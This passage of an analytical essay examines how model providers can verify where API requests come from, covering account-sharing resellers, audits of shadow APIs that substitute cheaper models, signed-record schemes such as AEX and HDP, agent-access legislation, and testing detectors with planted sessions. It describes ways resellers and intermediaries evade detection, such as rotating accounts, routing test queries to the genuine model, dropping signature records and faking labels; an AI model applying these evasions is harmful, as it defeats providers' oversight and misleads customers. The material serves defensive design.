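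Location also becomes unreliable. Qian reaches Claude from mainland China through a server in Singapore, which she reports had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026. Singapore also has many technology companies, so that figure doesn't show how much of the traffic comes from China. According to Okta, Anthropic developed a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, but planned to remove the system because the company had other methods. A time zone would be weak evidence, since customers in countries where Anthropic sells Claude can share it.

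When a station's requests reach the provider's own API, the provider still runs the model and can refuse a request for help with a weapon, whoever sent it. For these requests, Qian goes too far in arguing that the station's operator, and not the model provider, controls how these customers use the model. But the provider can no longer tell whether the same person asked a related question through another account yesterday, or keep that person out by banning the account.

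#### What can still reveal a pool

The content of the requests can show that an account has several users. A coding harness often includes the name of the working directory and details of the user's computer in each request. If requests from a personal subscription contain details of 30 unrelated computers within an hour, the owner is probably sharing it. The same pattern on a company's API account could come from 30 employees.

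Moving customers between accounts leaves another sign, because an account may send the fortieth turn of a conversation without having sent the first 39. Qian notes that this also raises the customer's costs, because it prevents prompt caching. But a lawful gateway that balances load between several accounts could produce the same pattern, so a provider would need to know how its large customers route their traffic.

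A provider can also buy access from a station, send requests it will recognise when they arrive, and note which accounts they come from. If the station has 100 accounts and chooses one at random for each request, the provider would identify about 63 of them after 100 test requests and about 95 after 300. Stations replace their accounts often, so the list would soon be out of date. It would also include accounts whose owners had only lent or sold their unused allowance.

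This works only if the requests reach a company that can search for them. If Poison Claude sent Anthropic's test requests through Bedrock, Anthropic wouldn't see them arrive and would need AWS's help. Poison Claude advertised Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic released all of these models before the retention rules for Fable, so AWS wouldn't have the prompts afterwards and would have to look for the test requests as they came in.

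## Signed records that cross several intermediaries

A transfer station's customers receive answers labeled with the name of an expensive model but can't see which model wrote them. A router or station ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens another to the provider. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the customer's program therefore can't tell the provider's answer from a substitute.

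### An audit of unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models under their own credentials, get around regional limits, and don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers started with 2,113 papers with public code from two AI conferences held in 2024. Of the 92 projects that called a model API, 21 used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same server addresses, collected new addresses from the code they found, and repeated the search until no more turned up. They found 17 services used in 187 papers. The results in those papers may describe a different model from the one named.

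Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular services, or 24 combinations, in three ways:

- Model fingerprinting sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.
- Model equality testing compares a sample of the reseller's answers with a sample from the official API, to see whether one model could plausibly have produced both.
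- Benchmarks compare scores on standard tests, such as medical exam questions.

Eleven of the 24 combinations (46%) failed the fingerprint test because their answers looked more like another model's. The equality test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, while chance would produce about three. On the medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three resellers, although its fingerprint matched at all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the right model but cut its reasoning to save money.

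When the researchers tried the fingerprint test on servers whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm. It is less certain which models were substituted. Only four of the 11 matched another developer's model, while the other seven matched a relative of the advertised one. Two of those relatives were more expensive than the advertised model, and a reseller has little reason to substitute a more expensive model. At two services, GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet lost only 2 to 8 percentage points on a mathematics competition. A model that small should have done far worse, so the test may have misidentified the substitute.

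Zhang and colleagues describe three price patterns:

| Advertised model | Price compared with the official one | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | About 7 times as high | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| GPT-5 | The same | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% higher | Qwen2.5-7B |

Across the 24 combinations, price didn't predict how much accuracy a service lost, though a sample of only three services could easily miss a connection. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Answers differed from the official API's at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so a low price is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a reseller's answers differ.

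#### What customers can check

Zhang and colleagues recommend that customers use the official API wherever they can. Anyone who uses a shadow API should first run four checks, and avoid the service if it fails one:

1. Run at least 24 fingerprint questions.
2. Run the equality test against the official API.
3. Run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions and look for large swings in accuracy or response time.
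4. Find out which legal entity operates the service and whether it is registered.

They also recommend repeating a few fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests, because resellers can change models without notice. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a flag.

Wu and colleagues also found problems that a check of the model's identity wouldn't reveal. Four resellers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API counted for the same request. One of these five, where the researchers could see the account balance, charged for the extra tokens. The reseller may have added hidden instructions or inflated the count, and the customer can't tell which.

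Testing whether a reseller provides the model it claims to can now cost less than five cents. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, send 250 short requests, such as asking the model to pick a number from a list, because models differ in which answers they give most often. But a reseller that recognises the questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Partial substitution is hard to detect even if the reseller doesn't recognise the test. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, tests detected only 4% of cases in which Luna, a cheaper related model, replaced Astra in a quarter of requests.

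### How AEX works

A signature from the provider would be stronger evidence, because a reseller can't produce one without the provider's key. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to attach such signatures to existing model APIs. AEX, short for Attestation Extension, adds one field to the request and one to the response. Without an intermediary, it works like this:

1. The application chooses which fields of its request the signature must cover, and adds a nonce.
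2. It converts the covered fields to canonical JSON. JSON is the text format that most model APIs use, and programs can write the same data with different spacing or field order, or write 1 as 1.0. Canonical JSON has only one form for each set of data.
3. It computes a hash of the result. Any change to the covered data produces a different hash.
4. The provider computes the same hash from the request it receives, hashes its answer, and signs the two hashes together.
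5. The application fetches the provider's public key from a fixed address on the provider's website. It checks the signature and compares both hashes with its own.

The application has to decide in advance whose keys it trusts. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft for a simpler kind of signed record, warns against trusting a key just because it arrives inside the record, since anyone can create a key and sign with it.

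Providers often send a long answer in pieces, and AEX links the pieces in a chain:

$$\text{chain}_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{chain}_{i-1} \,\|\, H_i)$$

Here SHA-256 is the hash function, the bars join two values, and H<sub>i</sub> is the hash of piece i and its position. If someone removes piece 7 of 40, the chain no longer produces the final value the provider signed. If the answer breaks off early, the final signature is missing.

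#### An example with three parties

Suppose the developer's application sends request 23 through a router. The router adds an instruction not to reveal personal data and forwards the request to the provider. The provider sends its answer in pieces, and the router joins them into one message. This produces four hashes: R1 for the original request, R2 for the request with the added instruction, A1 for the provider's answer and A2 for the joined message. The application receives four signed records:

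| Signer | What the record states |
|---|---|
| Router | Request R1 became R2 |
| Provider | Request R2, which started as R1, produced answer A1 |
| Router | Answer A1 became A2 |
| Router | A2 is the final answer to R1 |

The application can calculate R1 and A2 itself. It has no access to the data behind R2 and A1, but it can check that each record starts where the previous one ended. The next table shows which changes this would expose.

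| What happens | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the request before it reaches the router | The router's first record doesn't start from R1 |
| The router signs for one change but sends the provider another | The provider's record contains the hash of what arrived, not R2 |
| Another company's model answers | The provider's record is missing or has an invalid signature |
| Someone changes the answer after the router signs it | The message no longer matches A2 |
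| The router asks for a cheaper model from the same provider, and signs for the change | Nothing |
| The router rewrites the answer and signs for the change | Nothing |
| The provider itself runs a smaller model | Nothing |

In the fifth and sixth rows, the application can tell that the router changed something, but not what it changed. It can prevent this by refusing signed changes, but then it would also reject this honest router, which only added an instruction and joined the pieces. For requests, the application can compromise by having the signature cover only the model name. The router can then add an instruction without changing the hash, but it can't switch models unnoticed. The rest of the request, including the prompt, is unprotected.

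#### What Guan tested

Guan built a prototype of AEX with a gateway, two intermediaries and a simulated provider, all on one computer. All 60 automated tests passed, including tests with altered requests and interrupted answers. In 100 timed runs across five scenarios, every response passed verification, and the median time to check one ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, so the cryptography appears to take little time. Guan didn't test AEX with a real model service or independently written software, so the results don't show how it would perform between companies.

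AEX also assumes that the application trusts every signer it accepts. A dishonest router can sign a false description of its own work, so an application gains little by accepting the router's signature alone. It must also require the provider's record.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower scheme that depends less on the intermediary. The provider signs only the tool calls and the reason the model stopped, since these determine what an agent does next. Intermediaries can reformat the rest without breaking the signature. A small program on the customer's computer is set up in advance to expect the provider's signature, so it rejects any answer with its signature removed. In the researchers' tests, it rejected every altered response and no legitimate ones. The answer's ordinary text remains unsigned, so the scheme would protect chatbot users less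 than agent users.

### From signed answers to signed origins

If every AEX signature for request 23 is valid, the application knows that the answer belongs to its request. The provider still can't tell that test output, not the developer's typing, triggered the request, because the records don't cover what happened before the application sent it. A script that sent the same text would get equally valid signatures.

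An origin chain would have to travel with the request and give the provider evidence of where the request came from. *HDP* (2026) proposes such a chain for agents that pass tasks to one another. The chain starts with a signed record of a person's authorisation, and each agent adds a record whose signature covers all the earlier ones. If someone changes the second record, its signature and all the later ones fail.

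In HDP's first version, all signatures use the same issuer's key, so they can't prove which party added a record. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a system whose agents share a secret key. A valid authentication code shows that someone with the key produced it, but not that the original permission is unchanged. In a chain of separate companies, each company would need its own key.

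#### A trustworthy first signer

In the example, only the application can observe whether the developer pressed a key. Signing the application's statement would stop the router from changing it, but the statement could still be false. When OpenCode mislabeled a tool's screenshot as a user's message, the wrong label would have reached GitHub intact even with a signature. If the application runs on the developer's laptop, she can also make it sign anything.

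The application would have to sign a new statement for each request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that HDP records the person's authorisation only at the start of a session. One record could therefore accompany all 40 of the developer's requests, just as a delegation credential could. A more useful record would contain the hash of one request, the time, a nonce and the event that triggered the request, such as a keypress or a tool result, so that nobody could attach the record for request 1 to request 23.

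The US phone network has dealt with a similar problem. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, phone companies sign information about a caller's number so that later companies can check it. But in 2024 the FCC, the US communications regulator, noted that some companies rely on an intermediary further down the line to do all their signing for them. A rule in the Federal Register (2023) requires the first intermediary to authenticate a call that arrives unsigned from the company where it started. The call then has a signature, but from a company that didn't deal with the caller. Likewise, a router could sign a statement that request 23 came from a certain application, but it can't detect whether anyone pressed a key.

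#### Keeping earlier records

Even if each signature covers the earlier records, an intermediary can remove the last record and add its own, because the remaining records are still valid. To prevent this, each signer could name the next recipient. If the last remaining record names the application as recipient but the router presents the chain, the provider knows that the application's record is missing.

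An intermediary can also discard the whole chain and start a new one in its own name. No signature can reveal this, so the provider needs to know that an earlier record should exist. The provider could require by contract that every request from a router include a record from the application. US phone rules similarly require intermediaries to pass authenticated caller information to the next company unaltered, according to eCFR's *Caller ID authentication by intermediate providers*.

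Enforcement would be difficult at first. If requests passed through three intermediaries, and each forwarded the records 80% of the time, only 51% of requests would arrive with a complete chain. A provider that refused the rest would turn away almost half of its honest traffic, but accepting them would let a dishonest intermediary drop records without penalty.

#### A reason to take part

The scheme Luo and colleagues propose can start with one provider and one customer, who both benefit even if the reseller doesn't help. An origin chain, by contrast, requires extra work from the application and every intermediary, mainly for the provider's benefit. Phone companies have a strong reason to cooperate. As the FCC explained in 2026, they may accept calls only from companies that have filed their plans against illegal robocalls in a public database, so a company that doesn't file loses its connections.

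A model provider could similarly accept resold traffic only from registered intermediaries, or give higher limits to requests with complete chains of signed records. Higher limits would also reward applications for signing false statements, as Copilot's free "agent" requests rewarded false labels. Registration wouldn't affect transfer stations, because they send requests through what look like ordinary customers' accounts. The provider wouldn't expect a chain from those accounts, so a missing one wouldn't look suspicious.

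### Privacy and trade secrets

An origin chain can reveal more about a user than the provider needs. A record of each keypress would show when someone works and how closely she supervises her agent. If her computer signs every request with the same key, the provider could recognise her across resellers. An observer can also guess a short or predictable request from its hash, just as hashed email addresses can be guessed. Guan therefore recommends adding a long random nonce, which helps only against observers who don't know it.

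Resellers also have business information to protect. If a router passes on the application's signed record, the provider learns who the router's customer is and could offer that customer a direct contract. Guan notes that AEX records can also show the customer which intermediaries took part and what kinds of changes they made. A router that wins business by finding cheap suppliers may not want to reveal those suppliers.

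To keep the user's information from the router, the application could encrypt its origin record so that only the provider can read it. Luo and colleagues include an optional layer that encrypts whole messages this way, except for routing details such as the model's name. A router that filters prompts or stores answers for reuse couldn't work with encrypted messages, and a transfer station that makes its money from customers' logs would have no reason to accept them.

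To hide the application's identity from the provider, a registry could give the application a pseudonym, as Hadfield and colleagues propose for agents. The provider could still block an application that signs false records. For per-prompt pricing, the provider would need only this pseudonym and a statement of what triggered the request. For regional rules, someone in the chain must also check who the principal is, and the provider must either learn the result or trust whoever did the check.

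## Choosing what to require and testing whether it holds

A provider that charges per prompt needs different facts about the same request than one that enforces regional rules, so each should decide what it needs to know before choosing a technology. Choosing the evidence is the fourth step in the procedure below.

1. Name the decision. Write down what the provider will do differently depending on the answer, such as charge less, refuse the request or close the account.
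2. Name the meaning of origin that the decision depends on: which program sent the request, what triggered it, on whose behalf it runs, or who supervises the result.
3. List everyone who gains from a false label, and which false value each of them would choose. Include client developers and intermediaries as well as customers.
4. Choose evidence that the people on this list can't cheaply fake.
5. Decide what happens when the evidence is missing, and treat this separately from evidence that turns out to be false.
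6. Provide an appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision.

An auditor can follow the same steps, but should look for the decisions in the provider's systems rather than in its documents. Any use of a label to change a price, a limit or someone's access is a decision, and the designers may not have listed every one. For example, an engineer might have used a header meant for statistics to exempt some requests from a rate limit.

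The last step is easy to get wrong. For example, OpenAI's staff can't override a failed organisation check, so a customer who fails despite having valid documents has no one to review them.

### Three cases

The table applies the procedure to three rules that a model provider might want.

| Step | Discount for interactive use | Ban on unapproved resale | Limit on automated use of a dangerous capability |
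|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which price to charge | Whether to close an account | Whether to run the request |
| Meaning of origin | Whether a person set off this request | On whose behalf it runs | Who answers for it, and whether a person chose this action |
| Who gains from a false label | Customers and client developers | Resellers, their suppliers and their customers | Attackers, and researchers tired of confirming every step |
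| Evidence | A label that the client records at the moment of input, with a daily cap | Contracts, links between accounts, and test purchases | An identity check, a fresh confirmation and a volume limit |
| If it is missing | Charge the normal price | Ask a registered router why; do nothing about an ordinary account | Refuse this capability but keep ordinary access |
| Appeal | A billing correction | A review before closure | A fast review by a specialist |

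#### The discount

A coding agent on a customer's laptop can't prove that a person typed a prompt, so the provider has to accept a label it can't verify and limit how much a false label can save. If the discount is 2 cents a prompt, a script that labels 10,000 requests a day as typed saves $200 a day. A person who types a prompt every two minutes for eight hours sends 240. Capping the discount at 240 prompts a day would affect few honest users and reduce the script's savings to $4.80 a day.

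The rule should refer to a person's act rather than a keypress. Some people dictate their prompts, and others select words with a switch or their eyes. A client that checks for keyboard events would charge these customers the full price.

#### The resale ban

Here it doesn't matter whether a person typed the prompt, because a student and an agent using resold access both break the rule. An ordinary company has no obligation to send an identifier for each end user, so omitting them proves nothing, but a registered router whose contract requires identifiers is in breach if it omits them.

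Signs that many people share an account don't prove resale either. The provider should ask the customer before it closes the account, since closure could take an honest company's product offline. Asking gives a reseller a few more days of use, but the provider can cap the account's spending during the review.

#### The dangerous capability

If a model can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, the provider would need confirmation on a separate device, such as a touch on a hardware key, because an agent that controls a researcher's computer can click a confirmation on the same screen. Someone who has to touch the key 200 times a day will soon stop reading what they approve, so the provider could ask only before a few actions, like running an exploit against a new target.

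An exploit does the same damage whether a person or an automated agent sends the requests, which is a reason to limit volume for everyone. The identity check mainly helps here by letting the provider apply one limit to each principal across all their accounts.

Appeals have to be quick because a hospital's security team may need the capability during an attack. But the provider should keep it switched off until a specialist decides the appeal, since mistakenly restoring an attacker's access could be far worse than a short delay.

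### Three forms of rule

Rules about automation mostly take one of three forms, and they require different evidence.

| Rule | What the provider has to establish | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| No automated access | That a person is acting, every time | An agent uses an ordinary browser |
| Automated access only by a named, accountable operator | That the request comes from the operator it names | An unregistered agent poses as a person |
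| Limits on purpose or volume, whoever is calling | What the work is for, or how much one principal has used | A user misdescribes the work or splits it among accounts |

A complete ban on agents is the simplest rule to write but the hardest to enforce. It also makes little sense for a model API, which exists for programs to call, though consumer services have tried it. UA.News' *Yelp, Delta i banki ograniczają agentów AI w swoich usługach*, a Polish-language summary of a report by The Verge, says that Delta doesn't let agents book flights and that Charles Schwab, like JPMorgan, keeps them out of customer accounts. Users also complained that agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak. General bot protection can block agents even on a site that hasn't banned them, so a ban may reach further than intended.

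Courts may not treat a breach of such a ban as hacking, as Amazon found in its case against Perplexity. But the Ninth Circuit left room for contract and tort claims. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) advises retailers to prohibit automated agents explicitly in their terms. An explicit ban would strengthen a later lawsuit but wouldn't help a retailer recognise the agent.

Under the second form, a service admits agents whose operators it can hold responsible. Yelp admits agents only under a paid data licence, according to UA.News, and Meta has agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let its agent Muse shop on their sites.

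US senators have proposed laws that would support this form. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026) describes the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would make stealth AI crawlers disclose their identity and purpose. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act would extend parts of the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would also be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Knowing a bot's identity would be more useful to a website if someone were liable for the damage it caused.

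#### A right of access for agents

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* combines a named operator with limits on volume. It would also reduce a platform's freedom to refuse agents. Users could appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings for them "on the same terms as a user", and the platform would have to provide an interface for it.

Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the bill on June 29, 2026, and introduced it on July 21. The Senate record shows it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill isn't law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending in that committee.

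The June draft covers consumer-facing services with more than 50 million US customers in any month of the past year. These include AI services, so the provider of a popular chatbot might have to let other companies' agents into its users' accounts. A company that restricts its subscription to its own apps could then face a legal claim for access. An API sold only to developers probably wouldn't count as consumer-facing.

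An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, possibly by attesting to its own compliance. The agent would have to keep records of its actions and couldn't pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. A platform could refuse an agent if its provider hadn't registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the customer had withdrawn consent.

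A platform could also set thresholds for the number and type of requests and charge for use above them. The fees would have to be roughly proportional to the cost and risk of providing access, and an agent's provider could ask the FTC to review them. The platform could then charge for heavy automated use without proving that a particular request was automated, as long as the agent used the interface for agents.

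The draft's rules for refusals on security grounds are a useful model for any provider's appeals process. The platform would have to tell the agent's provider why it refused, report the refusal to the FTC, and allow time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The platform could keep the agent out during that time. The agent's provider could then appeal to the FTC, which could order access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's own evidence didn't support it.

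The bill depends on technology that isn't ready. It would have federal agencies write rules for verifying an agent's requests and find or develop standards for delegation credentials. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that the bill's prerequisites, including privacy and security protections, aren't yet in place. The timetable is also awkward because platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, while the FTC would have 180 days to write the authentication rules.

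Davis Wright Tremaine identifies two further gaps. The bill is written for agents that use a separate access point and doesn't cover an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to be the user. It also doesn't specify who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected, a valid credential would show whose agent made the booking, but not who should bear the loss.

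#### A limit on purpose

Anthropic is trying a rule that depends on what the work is for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses its own improvements to improve itself further. The company announced a voluntary version of the limit the same day, November 30, 2026. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

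This rule applies equally to a researcher typing a prompt and an agent running overnight, so Anthropic does not need to tell them apart. It does need to know which model someone used, when that model's training ended and what the work was for. Anthropic can log the first two on its own systems, but the purpose is harder to establish. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. A request to speed up a training program could serve either a safety experiment or the next model.

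Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line itself, and that the essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of the jobs that used the model. This is a fair criticism of the rule as announced, but it isn't hard to address. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Each project could register its purpose before using the new model, and an evaluator could compare a random sample of its requests with that purpose.

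The short wait reduces the temptation to cheat, and it also means the rule slows research very little. If a new model makes research 10% faster than its predecessor, waiting 14 days loses Anthropic about 1.4 days of work. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lose six to nine days on the same assumption. Reuters calls the measure a "speed limit" and adds in its other report that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

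### Testing a scheme

A provider can't measure a detector's mistakes from ordinary traffic alone, because it doesn't know the true origin of each request. It can, however, have testers create sessions whose origin it knows. Some testers type their prompts, others approve an agent's steps, and others leave an agent running or send its requests through a reseller. The testers keep a record on their own machines of what happened in each session.

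The testers should use ordinary customer accounts, and the people who run the detector shouldn't know which accounts these are. An internal account may be exempt from the checks, and staff who recognise a test may look at it more carefully than at other traffic.

#### What 300 sessions can show

Suppose the testers plant 300 automated sessions and the detector catches all of them. This doesn't mean that it never misses one. If its true miss rate is m and the sessions are independent, the chance of a perfect result is:

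$$(1-m)^{300}$$

A detector that misses 1% of such sessions has a 4.9% chance of a perfect result, and one that misses more has a smaller chance. A perfect result therefore bounds the miss rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. For a test without any misses, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sessions.

The bound rises if the detector misses a few:

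| Misses in 300 sessions | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

The result covers only the tactics in the test. If all 300 sessions used an agent in an ordinary browser, but half of the real offenders use a method that the detector never catches, the detector will miss at least half of the offenders. If the testers divide the sessions equally among three tactics, a perfect result can only show that the miss rate for each tactic is below about 3%. Running one script 300 times gives much weaker evidence than running 300 different scripts, because the sessions aren't independent.

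Engineers should use the detector's misses to improve it, but they then need new sessions for the next test. Good results on the old sessions may show only that they fixed those particular cases.

#### Buying from resellers

To test a resale ban, a provider can buy small amounts of access from a sample of resellers every week. It should record whether each reseller still works, what it charges, and how long it takes to resume service after the provider closes its accounts. Rising prices and longer interruptions suggest that the ban is making resale more expensive. The number of banned accounts is a less useful measure, because it also rises when resellers open more accounts.

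The audit of shadow APIs suggested that some resellers substitute other models. If a reseller sends the provider's test request to another company's model, the request never reaches the provider's detector, so the provider has to confirm that the reseller is delivering the provider's model before counting a missed detection.

Test purchases from resellers give money to businesses the provider wants to stop, so the provider should keep these purchases small and get legal advice. The test requests shouldn't contain anything confidential, because the reseller can read them. Results from resellers that advertise openly may not apply to those that sell only to people they know.

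#### Changing the labels

Testers can take valid requests in a test system and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Result the provider should see | Fault that another result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the label | The response chosen in step five | The server treats a missing label as the most favourable value |
| Change its value | A failed signature, or no benefit beyond the cap for an unsigned label | A claim that nobody checked decides the outcome |
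| Attach the label from another request | A refusal, because the label doesn't match this request | Someone can reuse one valid label many times |
| Send the request through a customer's gateway | The same label on arrival | Honest customers lose their labels on the way |

The testers should repeat these checks after each update and on every route that customers use, including cloud platforms and older versions of the client. A fix can easily miss one route, as the first version of GitHub's firewall fix did.

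#### Accessibility tools and lawful automation

A detector can have a low overall rate of false alarms and still wrongly flag a large share of a small group. If 1% of a service's users rely on assistive software, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of them and 0.2% of everyone else, the overall rate is only about 0.5%. A random sample of 1,000 honest users would include about ten who rely on assistive software. The detector would flag about three of them, and the provider could easily dismiss three complaints as bad luck.

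The provider therefore has to test these groups separately. It could pay people who use screen readers, dictation, switch controls or eye tracking to work as usual, and count how often the detector interrupts them. It should recruit many people instead of asking ten people for 30 sessions each, because one person's sessions are likely to produce the same errors.

Lawful automation needs the same test, including a nightly backup check, a company's customer service bot, a security team's scanner and an agent that a customer has properly authorised. The right result depends on the rule. A detector for the interactive discount should flag the nightly job as automated so that it is charged the normal price, while a detector for resale should not flag it.

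Testers can also check the appeals process by letting the provider restrict some honest test accounts, appealing through the public form, and recording how many regain access and how long it takes. If 50 accounts appeal and 20 are still restricted after a month, many real customers are probably in the same position.

### Comparing the gain with the cost

Planted sessions also help a provider estimate whether a false label is worth the risk. Let G be what someone gains from the false label, C the cost of producing it, q the chance that the provider detects it in time to prevent the gain, and P the additional penalty. Then:

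$$\text{expected profit} = (1-q)\,G - C - q\,P$$

If the result is positive, a person who cares only about money has a reason to lie.

Falsely labelling 240 prompts a day to get the discount saves a user $144 over 30 days, and almost all of that is profit because a free tool can change the label. If the provider detects 5% of offenders each month and makes them repay the discount, it would need an additional penalty of more than $2,700 to remove the expected profit. A penalty that large would be a bad rule because every honest customer whom the detector wrongly flagged would owe the same amount.

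Lowering the gain from false labels works better. A cap of 20 discounted prompts a day reduces that gain to $12 a month and the necessary penalty to $228. Better detection also helps. With the original cap and a 50% chance of detection, a penalty of $144 would be enough.

To deter resale, banning accounts quickly can matter more than catching every one. If a reseller pays $3 for an account that earns $1 a day, a ban after two days leaves a loss of $1, while a ban after ten days leaves a profit of $7. A provider that eventually catches every account could therefore still fail to deter resellers if its bans come too late.

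Some uses of a dangerous capability are worth so much that penalties hardly matter. Suppose an attacker expects $100,000 from a break-in, spends $2,000 on false identities and would lose another $1,000 if caught. If the provider stops 90% of attempts, the expected profit is still $7,100. If it stops 99%, the attacker can expect to lose almost $2,000. The AI Agent Accountability Act could increase the penalty for an operator within reach of US courts, but an attacker abroad may not expect to be punished, and a government's hackers may not care about profit. For these users, the provider has to refuse the request before the model answers it.
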